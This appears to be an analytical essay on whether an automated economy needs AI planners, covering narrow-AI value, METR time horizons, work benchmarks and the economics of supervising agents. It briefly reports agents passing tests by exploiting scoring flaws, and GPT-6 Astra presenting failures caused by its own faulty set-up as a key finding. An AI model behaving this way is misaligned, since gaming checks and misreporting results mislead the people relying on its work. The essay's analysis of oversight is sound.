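In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their outputs. Bengio and his colleagues make the fairly modest economic claim that such a system could help human researchers make discoveries faster and could serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

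The guardrail could be valuable because other companies build agents, so it would complement agents rather than replace them. As a replacement, a Scientist AI has the same limits as other advisers. Someone has to run the experiments, and the system may still need to plan to answer difficult questions. A user could also repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal and have a script carry out each answer. The designers could try to prevent this, but that a buyer might want to do it shows that the ability to act would add value.

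Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argue that tool AI can provide most of the benefits people want from AI. However, their "tools" include more than advisers. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would allow many systems that have only one or two of these. A self-driving car could qualify because it is narrow, though it plans and acts by itself. Their claim is therefore mostly about how much value is available without combining generality and autonomy, and it could be true even if AI systems that plan were widespread. Testing it would require figures on what narrow systems earn and a way to compare growth with and without general agents.

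### Carlsmith's reasons for doubt

In 2021, Carlsmith listed five reasons why an automated economy might not need strategically aware planners, drawing heavily on unpublished notes by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. One was that most AI systems at the time lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and Carlsmith thought this might indicate which kinds of systems would be economically useful in future. Leading developers now sell agents built on reasoning models, so this argument now counts in favour of strategically aware planners.

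Another reason was specialization. Factories benefit from workers who each do one job, and a specialized AI may have less need to plan or to understand the wider world. This reason is much weaker now that companies can give a general model a specialized job. Carlsmith anticipated part of the problem, noting that developers were already training AI on huge collections of internet text, which he thought a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. A model that handles only carrier complaints may still contain a great deal of knowledge about contracts, courts and company politics.

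The reason that has held up best is that many tasks don't seem to need planning. Carlsmith's examples were translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond. None of these has come to require an agent, although he limited the point to the performance levels of the time. He also raised the possibility that most or all of the tasks that bring real power would not need planning either. That looks less likely now that developers rely on agents for large changes to software.

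Carlsmith's remaining reasons were that developers might choose other systems because of the dangers of planners, and that planners might deserve moral concern. Both may affect how companies build and treat agents, but neither has stopped them from selling agents. Carlsmith had warned that not everyone would give such concerns the same weight.

### A chief executive in four parts

Modular designs seem to offer the benefits of planning without a planner. Carlsmith's automated chief executive, made of four systems that don't plan, is a good test of this. Suppose it runs the online shop (the figures here are invented). One system generates plans for next year. A second predicts that selling customers' addresses to advertisers would raise earnings by $120,000, opening another warehouse by $90,000 and signing an exclusive contract with one carrier by $60,000. A third predicts that a human panel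 would find the sale of addresses illegal or unethical. That leaves the warehouse as the best option, and a fourth system divides it into jobs for other software, such as finding a site, negotiating the lease and moving the stock.

None of these systems is trying to make the shop richer. The earnings predictor would score a rival's plan in the same way, and the system that divides up the work would also do so for a bad plan. Together, though, they plan and act, and the shop's objective comes from how they are combined. If the owner replaced the earnings predictor with one that estimated delivery times, and had the first system generate plans to suit, the combined system would pursue punctuality instead. Carlsmith stresses that the designers combine the parts deliberately, in order to get a planner.

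The modular design does let the owner inspect and test each part. Suppose the first system generates 100 plans that would each earn $50,000, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. The top-scoring plan will appear to be worth about $75,000 on average, because choosing the highest score tends to choose the largest overestimate. A second predictor with independent errors would value the same plan at about $50,000. Drexler counts independent checks like this among the main advantages of services. Such checks are harder if the forecasts are made inside a single opaque agent.

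The owner could also judge the plans personally, choose from the best three, or read the lease before it is signed. Carlsmith adds that a human step is a safeguard only if it constrains what the system does. If the owner approves everything, the shop will run as it would without an owner.

Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once they can't improve on an AI's advice and another AI can carry it out just as well. The separate systems would then merge into one, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but he expects senior people to keep their authority because handing over higher-level decisions would carry more risk and bring less benefit.

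They may both be right, but about different decisions. Choosing from three plans once a year takes an afternoon, and a mistake could ruin the shop, so the owner has good reason to keep that job. Approving each task that the fourth system assigns could fill the owner's week and catch few serious errors, so the owner will probably stop giving those approvals first.

The shop is paying for planning whichever checks the owner keeps, because dividing the work among modules preserves places where people can check it but doesn't remove the planning. If services like these sell well, Drexler will have been right that businesses can manage without a single all-purpose agent. Carlsmith's claim about usefulness would also still hold, because his definition of a planner includes systems whose parts don't plan.

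## How much value comes from narrow AI?

Drexler expected that many bounded systems, each with its own job, could cover most of what people want from AI. Companies have run narrow systems on a large scale for many years, so there is some evidence about what these systems earn. Advertising probably earns the most. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from advertisements. Machine-learning models choose which advertisements each user sees, mainly by predicting who will click or buy.

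Meta's revenue grew 28% in a year because it showed 14% more advertisements and charged 12% more for each. Better predictions from those models could have helped with both, since advertisers pay more to reach likely buyers. More users or a good year for advertisers could also have helped, and company accounts don't separate these causes, so it would be a mistake to credit the models with the $60.8 billion.

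### Revenue handled and value added

Suppose the online shop puts a row of recommended products on its homepage, and customers buy $100 of goods through it. The shop then hides the row from a similar group of customers, who spend $80 on the same goods by searching for them and $15 on other things the shop sells. The recommender therefore added only $5 of sales, and a manager who credits it with the full $100 overstates its contribution twentyfold. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the goods, the recommender adds $1.50 of profit, so it is worth having only if it costs less than that.

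The invented $5 figure is fairly close to some real results. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of published trials, describes a field test in which the best of several methods raised sales by 3.6% compared with no recommendations.

The answer also depends on what would replace the system. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones to everybody, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. The researchers tested the model with a randomized experiment that changed how often users saw different categories, and its predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of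 0.86 with the results. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and viewing isn't revenue, because subscribers pay the same however much they watch. Still, 4% is a useful estimate of how much a decade of better algorithms added to viewing at a company that already had a good one.

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, found a much larger effect. For a random subset of 555,800 customers, the researchers stopped the homepage algorithm from using personal data. According to CKGSB (2024), a Chinese business school where one of the researchers works, clicks on recommendations fell by 75% and the value of sales by 81%. The range of products on the homepage shrank from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots.

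That 81% is probably the fall in sales through the homepage recommendations, which corresponds to the $100 in the shop example. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment of the same size that customers who got less relevant recommendations used the search box more, so some of the missing sales probably happened elsewhere on the platform. The experiment also replaced a well-tuned system with a crude one, and a company that had to do without personal data for years would presumably build something better.

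In advertising, the cleanest evidence is about one input to the models, the data that Meta's advertisers can share on what people do on other websites and apps. This data helps Meta decide who should see an advertisement. For *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran a randomized experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers. The median cost of gaining a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16, and they estimate that it would rise to $49.93 without this data. Counting only these customers avoids the usual problem of crediting an advertisement with sales that would have happened anyway.

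Improvements to a mature system are usually small. PPC Land reports that a new way of ranking Alibaba's search results raised the value of sales by 0.36% in a 41-day test. That increase is worth paying engineers for at a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales, but it would be negligible for a small online shop.

Fraud detection has a similar problem, because the headline figure is usually the value of the payments a system stopped. The US Treasury, for example, credited machine learning with helping it prevent or recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Suppose the shop's fraud detector blocks $1,000 of orders, made up of $600 of frauds that a few simple rules would have caught, $250 of frauds that only the detector spots, and $150 of honest orders. The headline figure would be $1,000, but the detector has saved the shop only $250 in losses, less the profit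 on the $150 of honest sales and the goodwill of some annoyed customers.

### Predicting proteins and the weather

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is probably the most celebrated narrow system in science. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, often almost as accurately as an experiment would, but it doesn't choose research questions or run experiments.

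Google DeepMind reports that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures and that its free database has over three million users in more than 190 countries. If solving each structure would have cost $100,000, the total would be $20 trillion, several times what the world spends on research in a year. But nobody would have paid to solve most of those structures, so the $20 trillion reflects how many structures AlphaFold predicted rather than their economic value.

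In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the number of new experimental protein structures barely changed after AlphaFold's predictions became widely available in July 2021. Scientists kept running experiments and used the predictions as starting points for interpreting their data. Hill and Stein add that continuing the experiments may not be efficient, because tenured specialists may simply prefer to keep doing what they trained to do.

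Researchers compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. Other research on the proteins without a structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to the rest, and NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) puts the gap at more than 35% by 2024. This comparison comes much closer to measuring added value than a count of users does. But it only measures the change in one group relative to the other, so some of the extra work may have come at the expense of proteins with known structures.

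Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug, and found no increase so far for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. The estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. The most likely explanation is that drug developers need more than a protein's structure. They also need evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which AlphaFold doesn't provide.

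Innovation Growth Lab (2025) is somewhat more positive about applications. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Work building on it was also 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to be cited by a patent, but this effect was similar to that of other frontier work in the field. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) finds that AlphaFold also benefits researchers at lower-ranked universities, who have less access to expensive equipment.

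Weather forecasting shows how a narrow system can replace a step that was already automatic. Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a model trained on decades of weather data, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 test measures. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own machine-learning model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

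Weather forecasts are worth a great deal to farmers, airlines and electricity grid operators, but most of that value existed before machine learning. Machine-learning models add the benefits of slightly better forecasts and the savings in computing. They still depend on conventional methods for much of their training data and for the estimate of current weather from which each forecast starts.

### Why most inspection jobs were too small to automate

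*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines why narrow AI hasn't taken over every job that suits it, focusing on visual work such as checking products for defects or reading medical scans. The researchers identified 420 tasks in the US government's database of occupations that a computer vision system might do. Workers who knew each task estimated how accurate a replacement would have to be. The researchers then calculated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy and running it for five years, and compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

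One study uses the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6% of a baker's work, so automating it would save roughly $14,000 a year. Under the study's standard engineering costs, a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Even the "bare-bones" version, with free data and computing and a small engineering team, costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain.

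Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the bakery would save about $65,000 in salaries and spend about $720,000 on the bare-bones system. About 11 bakeries of this size would have to share the system to break even, or about 44 with the standard engineering costs. Both estimates exclude the cost of data and a salesperson.

Svanberg and colleagues found that vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and that automating them at 2024 costs made sense for only 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. The 23% would rise to only 30% if a system were twice as valuable as the worker, and to 49% with the bare-bones costs. Sharing would raise it most, to 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole country. These figures are rough, partly because the cost data stopped at 95% accuracy and about 40% of the tasks needed more.

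*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. It estimates that individual firms could profitably automate 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, including 8.4 percentage points from partial automation. The earlier estimate was 23%, but the two studies use different models, so the drop doesn't mean that automation became less attractive in two years. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice because the last few percentage points of accuracy are so expensive.

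That conclusion supports supervised workflows, but it depends on each firm building its own system. If one system served the whole economy, the study's figure would rise to 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points, because spreading the cost over many users makes the last few points of accuracy affordable. The need for salespeople, incompatible equipment and customers' reluctance to share information would keep the real figure lower, but the increase still weakens the argument that people will stay in the loop because removing them costs too much. Even with a shared system, computer vision would take over work that accounts for less than 4% of all US pay.

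The other big change since 2024 is that general models can now interpret images. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would entirely displace specialized ones, because factories keep their images private and each improvement costs more than the last. A manufacturer that wants to identify its own obscure spare parts from customers' photographs may still need a specialized model. But an online shop that wants to spot crushed boxes can send photographs to a general model and skip most of the engineering. Economies of scale, which hold back narrow AI, therefore favor general AI. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that adapting one general system might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, although recognizing a crushed box doesn't require planning.

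### Narrow systems that plan

The systems discussed so far mostly predict or classify. Others plan within a limited setting, and robotaxis are the most visible example. By September 2026, Google's sister company Waymo ran driverless services in 13 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. A robotaxi has to predict what a cyclist will do if the car pulls out, and choose its path accordingly, but it doesn't need to understand contracts or company politics.

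It is less clear whether the business is profitable. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover almost two miles of driving.

Rides also show that the right measure of value depends on the question. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other things may have contributed, but some passengers have surely switched. If a passenger pays Waymo $20 for a trip that would have cost the same with a human driver, Waymo gains $20 in revenue. The economy gains much less, mainly the driver's time and whatever the passenger prefers about Waymo's car. Waymo's gain is the right measure of companies' incentive to build planners, but it greatly overstates how much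 better off AI makes people.

An older example is ORION, software developed by the parcel company UPS to work out the order in which a driver should make the day's stops. UPS estimated in the 2010s that full use of ORION would save about 100 million miles of driving and $300 million to $400 million a year. ORION plans the route but a person drives the van, so it is tool AI that contains a planner. Because the estimate compares ORION's routes with the ones drivers took before, it is a better measure of the software's value than the revenue from the parcels.

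The data-centre cooling systems described earlier plan and act, but they only need a model of how pumps and fans affect temperatures and energy use.

All three show that a planner can be useful without understanding the world broadly. Carlsmith's argument is about planners that also have advanced capability and strategic awareness, and a company can make money from planning parcel routes without building such a system.

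### From past earnings to future work

Critics of the usefulness claim can use these results in two ways. First, they can argue that a great deal of value doesn't require a general agent. That seems right even if AI models add much less value than the revenue they handle. If Meta's models added only 5% to its revenue, as in the shop example, they would still bring in about $3 billion a quarter without a general agent.

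Narrow AI's success so far is weak evidence that it can do most of the remaining jobs, because companies started with the jobs that suited it best. A recommender makes the same kind of decision millions of times a day, finds out quickly whether the customer clicked, and does little harm when it is wrong. AlphaFold's developers had a huge public collection of solved structures to learn from and a clear test of success. By contrast, a shop manager deciding whether to sign a two-year contract with a carrier has perhaps three earlier contracts to learn from and won't know for a year whether it was a good idea.

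Drug research gives reason for caution about extrapolating the value of either narrow AI or agents. AlphaFold made predicting protein structures fast and cheap, but the other steps in drug research remain, and they are unlike structure prediction. Many of them are slow because cells and patients take time to respond, so even an agent that plans brilliantly would have to wait for the results.

Much of the remaining work may also consist of jobs that are each too small to justify a dedicated system. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Suppose the online shop has 40 such jobs, from checking returned goods to rewriting product descriptions, and each costs $1,500 a year in staff time. No one will build 40 systems at hundreds of thousands of dollars each, but one general model that can do all 40 jobs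 could save the shop up to $60,000 a year. That is a strong reason to buy a general system, but only some of the jobs, such as chasing a lost parcel through three companies, are a reason to buy one that plans.

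## How difficult a task can agents complete alone?

The best-known measure of how difficult a task AI agents can complete alone is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their main figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In an example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist takes about eight hours to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip.

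METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

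Next, an agent attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Here is an invented agent with a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success:

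| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But many buyers would want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50% before they stopped checking an agent's work.

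### What a four-hour horizon doesn't mean

Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for four hours. Many small jobs also don't add up to one long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, rewriting all the shop's product descriptions is a short task done many times. Chasing a lost parcel is more like a long task, because each company's reply affects what to ask next.

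An agent with a 50% success rate across a group of tasks may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for a buyer than a 50% chance on every task, provided the buyer can find out which tasks the agent reliably completes.

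METR times people who are as new to the project as the agent is. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Suppose a freelancer needs two hours to change a shop's checkout page, including 90 minutes to work out how the code fits together. The shop's own developer could do it in 30 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance of completing the change and saving the developer half an hour.

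Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A hundredfold difference would mean, for example, that an agent had a horizon of 40 hours in one field and 24 minutes in another.

Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that no computer can score, which makes them messier than METR's tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original set, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no early-2025 model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

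### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

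Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people each do 50 tasks that take 32 hours each would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's results from a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate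 of a doubling every seven months (*METR Time Horizons*).

The one-week figure is rough because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours, so it is hard to say how much of the increase since February is real. But even the lower end of that interval was more than twice GPT-5's horizon.

The new set also includes tasks that need judgement, and agents did worse on these. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, earned a grade of "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task,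 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The explanation probably lies in how models are trained. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can check a program or proof within minutes. This training is much harder when nobody can define success precisely or when confirming it takes months, as with choosing a new research direction. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

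This weakness matters for Carlsmith's argument because he says planning is most valuable when there is little room for trial and error, as with the shop's two-year carrier contract. Agents have instead improved fastest at work where they can run tests and try again.

### Does ten times longer mean the same step up in difficulty?

METR assumes that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty, whatever its original length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

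This suggests that METR's chart makes progress look faster than it was while the best models' horizons were in that range. This matters less for today's models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

A second criticism is that horizons in real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a trained model. Because success varies so much between kinds of work, a task's length alone is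 a poor guide to whether an agent will finish it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% time horizons for research inside the two companies. Faisal reports that these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The extrapolated estimates rely on converting models' scores on a general index of benchmarks into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion and not from METR's measurements. Employees may also have given the agents some impossible tasks, an objection that Naam tries to answer. But even if the true gap is only a tenth as large, a company that plans its staffing from the chart will expect too much of agents.

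### An office, a freelance market and 55 industries

Three newer tests use tasks from people's jobs. In the first, the research group Epoch AI gave models work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average across five kinds of task.

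A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled anyone who trusted the write-up.

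The top score rose in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent's check of its own work can't replace a check by someone else.

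The finding that AI completed no task up to standard understates what it can do, because Epoch removes a task from the test once AI can do it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test therefore covers only the tasks that remain, and would show little success even if agents already did half of Epoch's work.

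The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 a project. Human graders compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the main score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good, which is meant to reflect what a paying client would accept.

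When the index was launched in 2025, the best agent completed 6 of its 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed about 39 (16.1%), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. July's score is the latest available and predates all the models in Epoch's tests, so today's best agents would probably do better.

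Even a high score wouldn't show that agents could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two other tests of paid work, including OpenAI's GDPval. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds halfway through.

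The broadest of the three is Agents' Last Exam. Sun (2026, *Agents' Last Exam*) presents it as a way to close the gap between success on benchmarks and effects on the economy. When it came out in June, it had 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, built with more than 250 industry experts. The tasks include building a 3D model in engineering software and analysing brain scans (The Executive Brief, *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*). The best agent at launch passed 26.2% of the tasks, and the average across all agents on the hardest tier was 2.6% (Clauday, *Agents' Last Exam*).

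Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives the latest scores, on 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 56 tasks passed (45.9%). The next three models passed 53, 53 and 52, so the order at the top means very little.

Some of the rise from 26% also comes from a change in the benchmark rather than from progress. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of tasks on an earlier version with 147 public tasks. The same model passed 42.6% on version 1.1, so the new version alone may account for about eight points.

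### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | How it judges the work | What the score counts | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mostly by computer | Length of task completed half the time | About a working week |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Against verifiable outcomes | Tasks passed | 45.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | By people | Projects as good as a professional's | 16.1% (July) |
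| Epoch Automation Reports | By people | Requirements met | 82%, with no task up to standard |

Part of the disagreement comes from who grades the work. An automatic test checks only what someone thought to include in it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a program that emails customers about late parcels. The test might confirm that every affected customer gets one email with the right tracking number, but the manager would also notice that the email blames the customer for ordering late. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when they are graded on all of the work, not just the parts an algorithm can score.

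The kind of work also differs, so grading can't explain everything. Much freelance work is visual, and visual media was among the fields where agents did worst when Agents' Last Exam launched. Their pass rate there was below 30%, compared with above 60% in computational mathematics.

How much an agent can do alone also depends on context. METR's tasks, like most freelance projects, come with the necessary information, but at Epoch the agent has to find out for itself what the organization wants. For one task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer with the same task produced a clean, simple chart. The examples weren't enough, because the model also had to work out what they had in common.

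Partial credit causes the largest differences in scores. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, but its average score, which includes credit for unfinished work, was 77.4%. If a pass is worth full marks, its average score on the tasks it failed was about 58%.

Agents can meet a high share of requirements yet finish very few jobs. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time; at 82%, about 14%; and at 95%, about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands the job will miss several at once, so the true completion rates would probably be higher. But the calculation shows why partial-credit scores can rise for years before agents finish many jobs, and why the number of finished jobs can then rise quickly.

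Unfinished work is still worth something if a person can complete it. Someone who receives a report that meets 82% of the requirements has to find which 18% it misses before fixing them. For GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, that meant noticing that the main result came from a mistake in the set-up.

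## How reliable must an agent be to cost less than a supervised workflow?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the online shop has to update its delivery prices every month because its carriers change theirs. A freelancer would charge $200. An agent could do the job for $5 of computing, but if it puts wrong prices on the website, the shop loses $1,000 before anyone notices. For $30 of an employee's time, the shop could first check the agent's prices against the carriers' price lists. Whether it should pay for that check depends mostly on how often the agent gets the prices wrong.

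### Three break-even points

Let *A* be the cost of running the agent once, *v* the cost of a check, *H* the cost of having a person do the job, *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and *p* the agent's reliability. Assume to begin with that the check catches every failure, that the freelancer redoes any job that fails, and that the freelancer never makes a mistake. The expected costs are then:

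| Who does the job | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | *A* + (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Agent with a check | *A* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H* |
| Person alone | *H* |

The supervised agent costs less than the freelancer if *p* is above (*A* + *v*)/*H*, which is 35/200, or 17.5%. The agent alone costs less than the freelancer if *p* is above 1 − (*H* − *A*)/*L*, or 80.5%.

An unsupervised agent costs less than a supervised workflow only if skipping the check saves more than it adds in losses from failures. A failure costs *L* if it goes undetected and *H* if it is detected, so skipping the check adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(*L* − *H*). If *L* is greater than *H*, this loss is less than *v*, the cost of the check, only when *p* is above 1 − *v*/(*L* − *H*). For the shop, the threshold is 1 − 30/800, or 96.25%.

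Over a wide range of reliability, the agent is well worth having but the shop should still check its work. At 90% reliability, the price update costs an average of $55 with the check and $105 without it. At 98%, it costs $39 with the check and $25 without it.

The size of that range depends on the cost of a check:

| Cost of a check | Supervision beats a person above | Agent alone beats supervision above |
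|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7.5% | 98.75% |
| $30 | 17.5% | 96.25% |
| $150 | 77.5% | 81.25% |

The more a check costs, the stronger the case for letting the agent work alone rather than supervising it. If a check costs more than $156, supervision is never the cheapest option, and the shop should use either the freelancer or the unsupervised agent.

Cheaper computing makes agents more attractive compared with freelancers. It isn't by itself a reason to leave them unsupervised, because the shop pays the same computing cost whether or not someone supervises the agent.

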